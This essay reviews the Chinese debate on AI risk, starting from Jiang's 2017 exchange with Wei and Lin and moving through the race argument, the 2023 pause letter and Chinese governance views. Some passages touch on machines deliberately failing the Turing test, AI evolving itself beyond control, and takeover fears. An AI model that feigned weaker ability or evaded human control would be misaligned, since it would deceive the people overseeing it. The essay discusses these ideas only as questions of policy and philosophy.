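### What the experts said machines could not do

Li Jie agreed in 2015 that AI could learn, but only inside its program and within a designated field. He said that software doesn't think and that people have to program it. *To Find The Boundary of Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2016) counters that with deep learning, people set a goal and the network searches for a solution, which may be one nobody has thought of.

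Li's objection is now out of date. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had, with no human input, found the core of a new method for solving 3-SAT, a famous logic problem. The method refuted a hypothesis on which computer scientists had based many other results. People wrote the software that trained the model, but they didn't program the discovery into it.

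Li also said that machines could never have inspiration, which he described as sudden, intangible and impossible to code. The 3-SAT result is a counterexample if he meant a new and useful idea, but if he meant the experience of having one, his claim is about consciousness, which no algorithm can settle. Machines still aren't reliably original. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own work and found that they reused existing ideas and relied on first attempts.

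Another of Li's points has held up better. He said that AI might beat a person one-on-one but was unlikely to exceed the wisdom of a whole society. Most tests still compare machines with individuals or small groups. Jiang's point about the internet partly answers Li's, since machines can also work together.

Chen Zifu doubted that computers could simulate the brain soon. He said that a Google project had reproduced the work of perhaps 100,000 to a million brain cells, which might be less than a cat's intelligence. Understanding most of the brain's principles, he said, could take decades or even a century. This is a good reason to doubt that brain simulation is near, but Jiang's argument doesn't depend on simulating a brain.

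In the 2017 debate, Wei recalled the old argument that AI might succeed without copying the brain, just as engineers built aeroplanes once they stopped copying birds. He thought history had refuted this, because logic-based AI had failed. He also listed ways deep learning differs from the brain, such as using hundreds of layers where the cortex has six, and expected it to fail within a few years as a route to brain-like computing. But deep learning produced today's leading models without simulating a brain, so the comparison with aeroplanes now looks much better than he allowed.

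Chen was closer to Jiang on values. He said that human knowledge is sprawling and full of conflicting values, and that nobody can control what values an AI would form from it. This worry has held up well. Developers train models to behave as intended, but Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that such training "often generalizes poorly".

Wei's 2017 examples are mostly out of date. His puzzle about chickens and rabbits can be solved with two equations, c + r = 10 and 2c + 4r = 30, which give five of each, and machines can now write these equations themselves. In July 2026, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which is far harder than the entrance paper on which the Chengdu system scored 105.

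Wei also described a network that learns to predict the third side of a right-angled triangle from examples without discovering Pythagoras's theorem. That was a fair criticism of the networks he knew, but AI now proves new theorems.

Another of his examples is still hard for machines. A person taking an egg out of unfamiliar packaging thinks about how it might break, and would handle a bolt differently. Robots still lack some of this physical common sense, as Huang Tiejun said in 2026. Wei's "iceberg rule" is that nine-tenths of intelligence lies out of sight and AI has imitated only the visible tenth. The rule is about as hard to refute as Jiang's idea of a conspiracy, because whenever a machine masters something new, one can say that it belonged to the visible tenth all along.

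Consciousness remains unexplained, and Wei, who wanted research to stop short of it, called it one of four unsolved basic questions of science. Yu Hai told the audience that machines might predict what people like but would never understand why they love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*. A current model can write a good essay on either book, but that doesn't show whether it understands why people love the book. Unlike the danger Hawking described, Jiang's claim about emotion depends on whether machines can have this kind of understanding.

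### Xu Yingjin's case against the films

Xu's criticism of science fiction, published in August 2022, does not mention Jiang. It concerns films and television, and begins with the problem that an algorithm is hard to show on screen and no audience would sit through a five-minute explanation of a neural network. So filmmakers turn the AI into a character with a face, a personality and motives. Xu thinks this misleads people outside the cinema too. In 2017, for example, Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot with a human face, although in Xu's view it had none of the understanding a citizen needs.

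Xu complains that films present AI as a humanoid robot. Jiang avoids this mistake, since he argues in his discussion of the internet that a dangerous AI needs no body.

Jiang is more vulnerable to Xu's objection about all-seeing machines. In *I, Robot*, a central computer calculates that it must sacrifice some people to save the rest. Xu replies that computing power isn't knowledge, and that AI, as a transfer of human wisdom, can't exceed the present limit of that wisdom. Jiang rejected this limit in 2015, and AI's recent mathematical discoveries are strong evidence against it. But Xu also raises a good objection to Jiang's picture of machines united against everyone, arguing that humanity has no single interest on which such a machine could base its calculations. A real system would have to favour some groups over others, and would inflame existing conflicts between people.

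Xu also said that films such as *Her*, in which a man falls in love with a talking operating system, show a fluency far beyond existing technology. ChatGPT appeared three months later, yet in *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT*, Xu (2023) compared it to a tribal chief who has watched a visitor assemble a motorcycle thousands of times and can copy him without understanding the machine. In his example, ChatGPT is told that a company earned 3 million this year and lost 5 million last year, and is asked how much it earned this year. It answered minus 2 million in one version and 8 million in another. Xu concluded that nobody should expect real scientific innovation from ChatGPT, but later models have overturned that judgement.

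His criticism of films doesn't depend on those forecasts, but it may not apply to all fiction. Huang Mingfen (黄鸣奋, 2024), in *我国科幻电影智能机器人叙事的多维考察*, finds that robot stories also reflect real problems in research. Jiang's idea about the Turing test is in effect a very short science fiction story, and researchers have since tested a version of it. His use of *Lucy*, a film about a woman whose mental powers grow explosively because of a drug, is much weaker. He said it illustrated the step from strong AI to superintelligence, but a drug's fictional effect on a human brain isn't evidence of how quickly a computer would improve.

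## Should AI be held back, and how has the Chinese debate answered Jiang?

Lin Longnian gave machines and people equal odds of destroying each other. According to Wenhui Daily's record of the debate, Jiang immediately asked why, in that case, anyone was developing such machines now. He called for stopping some technologies at the source, not just regulating their use, and said the two edges of the sword were becoming increasingly unequal as the harmful edge grew.

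Jiang's reply to Lin is hard to fault, since nobody would board an aeroplane with a 50% chance of crashing, however good the destination. But Lin had made a quick remark, not an estimate, and Jiang gave no odds of his own. Without odds, his claim about the two edges is hard to assess, because a more capable machine also brings larger benefits. A system that can design a new poison can probably design a new medicine. The best reason to think the harm outgrows the benefit is that extinction, the worst harm Jiang feared, would also end the benefits.

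### Whether to keep the tiger

Later in the debate, Jiang brought up one of Wei Hui's slides, which said that nobody could be convicted when a driverless car had an accident, and asked what Wei could do about harms he had already noticed. Wei replied that researchers still understood these harms only shallowly, so they would keep advancing the technology. Jiang asked whether he saw a problem with that, and Wei agreed that there was.

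Wei gave an example from a 2016 electronics show in Las Vegas. A driverless car that reads traffic lights with a camera can confuse them with other red and green things in the street. Engineers could instead give every crossroads an internet address, so that the car finds its position by GPS and looks up the light online. Wei said this sounded perfect in theory, but a hacker who broke into the website could change the signal and cause a crash. He said a designer would try it anyway because it was new.

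Jiang compared AI to a tiger, using a Chinese idiom about people who rear one and suffer for it (养虎为患). He said people trust to luck and tell themselves that the tiger is still small and far from eating anyone. He asked whether it wouldn't be more reasonable to consider the dangers before deciding whether to keep it. Wei answered that when the risks were small or still controllable, researchers thought more about whether something was technically challenging or feasible.

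Wei was describing how researchers behave more than defending it, so his answer is good evidence for Jiang. If researchers set the risks aside while they are small, somebody else has to notice when they grow. Carrying on can be defended, because people often learn about a technology's dangers by studying it. A team that tested the traffic-light system on a closed track could find its weakness without hurting anyone. But this justifies only experiments, not putting the system on public roads.

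One weakness of the comparison is that everyone knows what a tiger cub grows into, but nobody can be sure whether a new technology is a tiger or a cat. Liang Zheng (梁正), who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, discussed this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in Wenhui Daily's *新技术总会伴随新风险* (2023). Regulators can't predict a technology's effects before it appears, and afterwards it is often too late or too expensive to act. Liang thinks people have always found a way out by adapting. Carmakers fitted brakes before they sold cars in large numbers, and they were still adding safety features such as airbags generations later.

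The comparison with cars is only partly reassuring, though. When a badly designed car kills some people, the maker can improve the next one, but Jiang was worried about a mistake that might leave nobody to make improvements. Liang himself admitted that AI was arriving unusually fast.

### If China stops, others will go ahead

Lin's main objection to stopping AI at the source was that American and British scientists would still speed up their research if China didn't develop it. He said that a country whose science stops ends up "backward and beaten" (落后挨打), as China was a century ago, or is wiped out. The phrase recalls China's defeats by foreign powers from the Opium War onwards, and it matters a great deal to a Chinese audience.

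Jiang agreed that others would go ahead. He then cited Albert Einstein, who helped start the American atomic bomb project by writing to President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany was working on such a bomb. Jiang said that Einstein signed a declaration late in life demanding a ban on nuclear weapons, because he had come to see that the bomb was evil in itself and that he had acted only because he had no choice.

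This simplifies the history. The 1955 manifesto that Einstein signed with Bertrand Russell mainly asked governments to give up war, and treated renouncing nuclear weapons as a useful step. More importantly, Germany never came close to building a bomb, and the United States continued its project after Germany surrendered. So a race can start from a mistaken belief about a rival and continue after the reason for it is gone. Jiang could have made both points against Lin, but didn't.

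Jiang's book *What Should We Let Science Do Today?* divides science and technology into four types. He named two of them: work that is highly contested and unnecessary, and work that is highly contested but that people now have to do. He put AI in the second group and gave military AI as his example. He said that if China developed it, it should do so in the same frame of mind as Two Bombs, One Satellite (两弹一星), the state programme that produced China's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite.

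That frame of mind, which Jiang didn't describe, may resemble the reluctance he saw in Einstein. When China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, its government said it had been forced to develop the weapon, promised never to use it first and proposed that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons.

This concession removes much of the call for restraint. Jiang's own classification implies that China should not stop AI at the source, at least not alone. He put AI as a whole in the second group, though one could read him as exempting only military AI. He can still argue for an agreement between countries, and for holding back wherever falling behind would do little harm, as in his advice on industrial robots. But a government that accepted everything he said that evening could have kept funding AI, including weapons, even if it felt worse about doing so.

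He may have conceded too much. The race argument is strong when the danger is a rival's power, because an army without drones is at a disadvantage against one with them. It is much weaker when the danger is a machine that nobody controls, since it would also threaten the country that built it. Suppose each country's project has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. Two projects then carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. By starting its own project, the second country protects itself against domination by the first but nearly doubles the risk of disaster for everyone, including its own people.

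Neither Jiang nor Lin separated these two dangers. In the printed record, the tiger comparison comes after the concession, so Jiang evidently didn't think the race argument had settled the matter. But he never explained what a country should do about AI developed by another country.

### Is science only a tool?

Yu Hai asked whether scientists should consider the possible consequences of their work or put scientific truth above everything. Lin answered that science is a neutral tool and that harm comes only from those who use it. He said that scientists were not to blame and that fearing science did nothing for the nation's survival. Many Chinese AI researchers described their field in similar terms. Zhu Yehua reports that Wang Feiyue (王飞跃) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told People's Daily two days after the debate that AI was a new kind of tool created by human intelligence.

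Jiang does not reply directly to Lin's remark in the printed record, but he had already called the atomic bomb evil in itself, which contradicts the view that tools are neutral. He also imagined machines that fail the Turing test on purpose. If such machines ever existed, they could do harm that no human user wanted, so Lin's view would no longer cover every case.

Lin's own field is also a problem for his view. He had said earlier that, by Jiang's reasoning, his research on animal brains was also evil because it killed animals. He agreed that it was, but said the knowledge could save patients with brain diseases. That may well be a good justification, but scientists cause this harm while doing the research, before anyone has used the results.

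Li Siwen (李思文), a Wenhui Daily reporter, later asked Lin why he expected the good to outweigh the harm. In the printed exchange, Lin answered that people had built weapons of mass destruction and were still here, and that earlier extinctions came from changes in the environment, not from the actions of a species. This is weak evidence, because people can only look back on a history in which they survived, and they have driven many other species to extinction.

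Chinese scholars had argued about the neutral-tool view before. In *科学不是人* (2010), Liu Huajie (刘华杰), a philosopher at Peking University, attacked an article by Zhang Kaixun (张开逊), who had called science and technology tools with no values or responsibilities of their own. Zhang objected to the phrase "double-edged sword" because he thought it blamed the sword for what people did with it. Liu answered that science and people are deeply connected and that anyone who tries to separate them has an ulterior motive. The accusation seems unfair, since Zhang wanted people to take responsibility. But Liu was right about the connection, because people choose what to research and often know what others will do with it.

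Yuan Wei (袁伟, 2021), in the Marxist essay *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？*, goes further than Lin and argues that AI can never rule people. In his view, practice, the purposeful and self-aware activity through which people change the world, distinguishes them from AI. AI only carries out instructions, and AlphaGo didn't know it was playing Go. Yuan concludes that AI's benefits and risks depend on how people use it, and ultimately on the economic system. Like Liu Haijun, he blames private ownership for unemployment. He adds that capitalism could lead to AI being used in war, and thinks that socialism would keep the risks small and controllable.

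But AlphaGo won without knowing that it was playing, and a machine might also do harm without knowing it. Yuan also accepts that capitalist countries could destroy humanity by combining AI with nuclear weapons. Socialism in China would not protect against that, so even on his account China has a strong interest in what other countries build.

Yuan's essay is not a reply to Jiang. He names Hawking and the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳) among those who fear for humanity. He cites another article from the 2017 issue of *探索与争鸣* that carried Jiang's essay, but not the essay itself.

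### A limit at consciousness

Wei was more open to restraint than Lin. When Yu mentioned the ethical limits on cloning, Wei called the cloning laws a good model and asked whether AI should have a similar one. He said researchers had gone from simulating calculation to simulating reasoning and memory, and might have to hold back when they came to simulating consciousness.

He supported this with two films, a kind of evidence Xu Yingjin distrusts. In *I, Robot*, as Wei tells it, a company wants to destroy the only robot that has become self-aware and can dream. In *A.I.*, a robot boy who never ages outlives his parents, misses them endlessly and finally sinks himself in the sea. The machine is the victim in both stories, so they give reasons to avoid creating something that can suffer. That is a serious concern, but it is different from Jiang's concern that AI threatens humanity.

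Lin soon disagreed. He expected conscious robots to become a very important direction for brain-like AI and said that every country would invest heavily in it. So the race argument counts against Wei's modest limit as well as Jiang's more ambitious one. Cloning is easier to restrain because a country gains very little military or economic advantage from cloning people.

A cloning law is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can establish whether a doctor has implanted a cloned embryo, but there is no agreed test for whether a program is conscious. Wang Yanyu doubts that a machine will become conscious and decide to control people. He worries more about AI that forms its own goals and acts on them. Such AI could be dangerous without being conscious, and people could at least observe what it did.

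Wang also has good evidence that voluntary limits fail. In July 2018 about 2,400 researchers signed a declaration against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on fully autonomous weapons, and the meeting agreed only on non-binding recommendations. Wang partly blames the belief that science has no forbidden zones. He wants red lines for research itself, and policies to warn, punish or stop those who cross them.

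This is close to stopping at the source, but it doesn't show that Jiang influenced him. Wang credits the idea of knowledge that brings ruin (致毁知识) to Liu Yidong (刘益东), who introduced it in 1999. In the more recent *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng Chunlu (翁春露, 2025) of the Central Party School draws on the Chernobyl disaster and calls for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and systems that can tolerate errors.

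### The six-month pause

The question of whether to stop developing AI became much more practical in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing AI more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. More than a thousand people signed it, including Zeng Yi (曾毅), who directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

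Zeng explained his reasons to Wenhui Daily in May. Large models were developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. Companies were all building them, but few talked about how to prevent the risks. He thought people were trying out the technology too early and too aggressively. He didn't expect six months to be enough, but he thought it would be better than making no preparations.

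Unlike Jiang, Zeng regarded the AI of 2023 as an information-processing tool with no real understanding, and worried that people would give it responsibilities it couldn't bear. A few weeks later, he wrote for 环球网 that scientists' recent warnings were meant to find a steadier way of developing AI, not to obstruct it. According to Wenhui Daily, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to warn about AI, considered the idea of stopping it too naive.

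By February 2026, Zeng's view of the danger was much closer to Jiang's. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he says that a superintelligence might have thoughts people can't understand, and that even small differences between its goals and human values could be catastrophic. He doubts that training on human feedback, the current way of giving AI human values, would work on it. He answers the race argument by saying that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone requires cooperation. He would rather slow down than rush into an irreversible danger.

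That is a good answer if the leading countries share his estimate of the danger. A government that thinks superintelligence is safe, or far away, has much less reason to cooperate.

### The official line

Chinese policy has mostly aimed to regulate AI while developing it. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI. Liang Zheng highlighted their requirements for reliable sources of training data, disclosure of AI-generated content, and liability for damage. These rules would restrict how companies build and offer AI but wouldn't prohibit more capable systems. Zeng describes China's approach as coordinating development and safety.

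Xue Lan (薛澜), who heads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, gave a fuller account to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, in an interview that Pekingnology (2026) translated. He is a scholar, not a government spokesman, but he strongly supports the official approach. He praised China for legislating quickly when a problem emerges, but also said that regulation tends to lag behind technology and that new problems call for preparation in advance. If AI is like Jiang's tiger, waiting for a problem to emerge before legislating could mean waiting too long.

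Xue insisted that humanity must keep ultimate control of AI. He said that more and more people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he did not answer directly, but described the danger of AI improving itself without human engineers and said people had to avoid that stage. This would limit a line of development as well as a use, so it is closer to Jiang's position than the 2023 rules are. It is also a more practical limit than Wei's, because an inspector could check who designs and approves each new model.

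Some Chinese writers think fear of AI already has too much influence. The essay *中国人工智能立法* (2026), in the Hong Kong journal *二十一世紀*, says that China will move ahead with drafting an AI law and warns against letting anxiety about risk dominate it. It objects to treating AI as a single thing because systems differ in ability, stage of development and setting. Jiang's classification is open to that objection, since it puts all of AI in one group.

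Public statements are an imperfect guide to what Chinese experts believe. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that prominent people generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines in public, although they have considerable freedom where policy is unsettled. Few of them publicly call for a complete stop, but we can't infer from this how many privately want one.

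### What AI can do and what it should do

Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, reject Jiang's fear of an AI takeover but propose a remedy close to his. In *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”* (王前、张卫, 2026), they argue that people shouldn't do everything AI makes possible. They want experts to assess possible directions in advance and decide which may continue and which should stop.

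Their reasons concern ordinary life. They retell the ancient story of Cook Ding, a butcher whose skill with a knife was good for his body and mind, and imagine an intelligent knife that cuts up an ox better than he can. The knife would be expensive to make and repair, the oxen would have to travel to it, and the cook would lose his work and its benefits. They argue similarly that a child learning calligraphy would get beautiful characters from an automatic brush but none of the experience that earlier generations passed on by hand.

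These examples support choosing carefully more than banning anything, since a butcher who works sixty hours a week might welcome the knife. But Wang and Zhang agree with Jiang on an important point: AI may weaken human abilities so gradually that people notice only when it is too late to recover them. They also see why debates like the one in 2017 go wrong. Engineers and officials tend to stress the benefits, while scholars in the humanities stress the ethics and may miss the real problem in the technology. Wang and Zhang therefore want the two sides to make these assessments together.

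Wang and Zhang dismiss the idea of AI ruling people as a misunderstanding of how AI works. They say it imitates the left half of the brain and slow, deliberate thinking, and can't replace the fast, intuitive thinking of the right half. This is a poor argument, because the two halves divide thinking much less neatly than that, and AI researchers have often compared neural networks to fast intuition. Wang and Zhang do not cite Jiang or answer the race argument.

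### Stronger shields and peaceful coexistence

Huang Tiejun also signed the 2023 letter. According to Logogram, he had written about a machine "superbrain" as early as 2015, the year of Jiang's first warning in Wenhui Daily. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that it might be a devil. In 2025 he said that one shouldn't blunt a spear because it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. He apparently still stood by the letter, although a pause would at least temporarily stop AI from being made more powerful. Logogram also notes that the academy he chairs has not produced much safety research.

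Zhou Bowen (周伯文), who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes that safety and capability should advance equally, along a 45-degree line on a graph. Taken literally, this would require developers to slow down whenever safety fell behind, which is a stricter demand than Huang's. But safety and capability cannot be measured in a common unit, so a developer could nearly always claim that the two were advancing equally.

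In June 2026 Huang, the head of a leading AI institute, told 智东西 that AI capable of evolving by itself was feasible but not controllable. Jiang would presumably have seen this as a reason to stop. Huang didn't want to exaggerate the danger, and said that because AI needs electricity while people need food, the two might be able to coexist rationally.

He was more confident about robots. He said developers would never let them act as they pleased, and could monitor what they perceived and intended, correcting them before they acted. That may be true of the robots he had in mind, but it is hard to see how it could remain true of a machine whose evolution nobody controls.

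The argument about food and electricity is also weak. People need electricity too, and farms and power stations both take up land. Two species can come into conflict without eating the same things, and people have wiped out many species by taking over their habitats.
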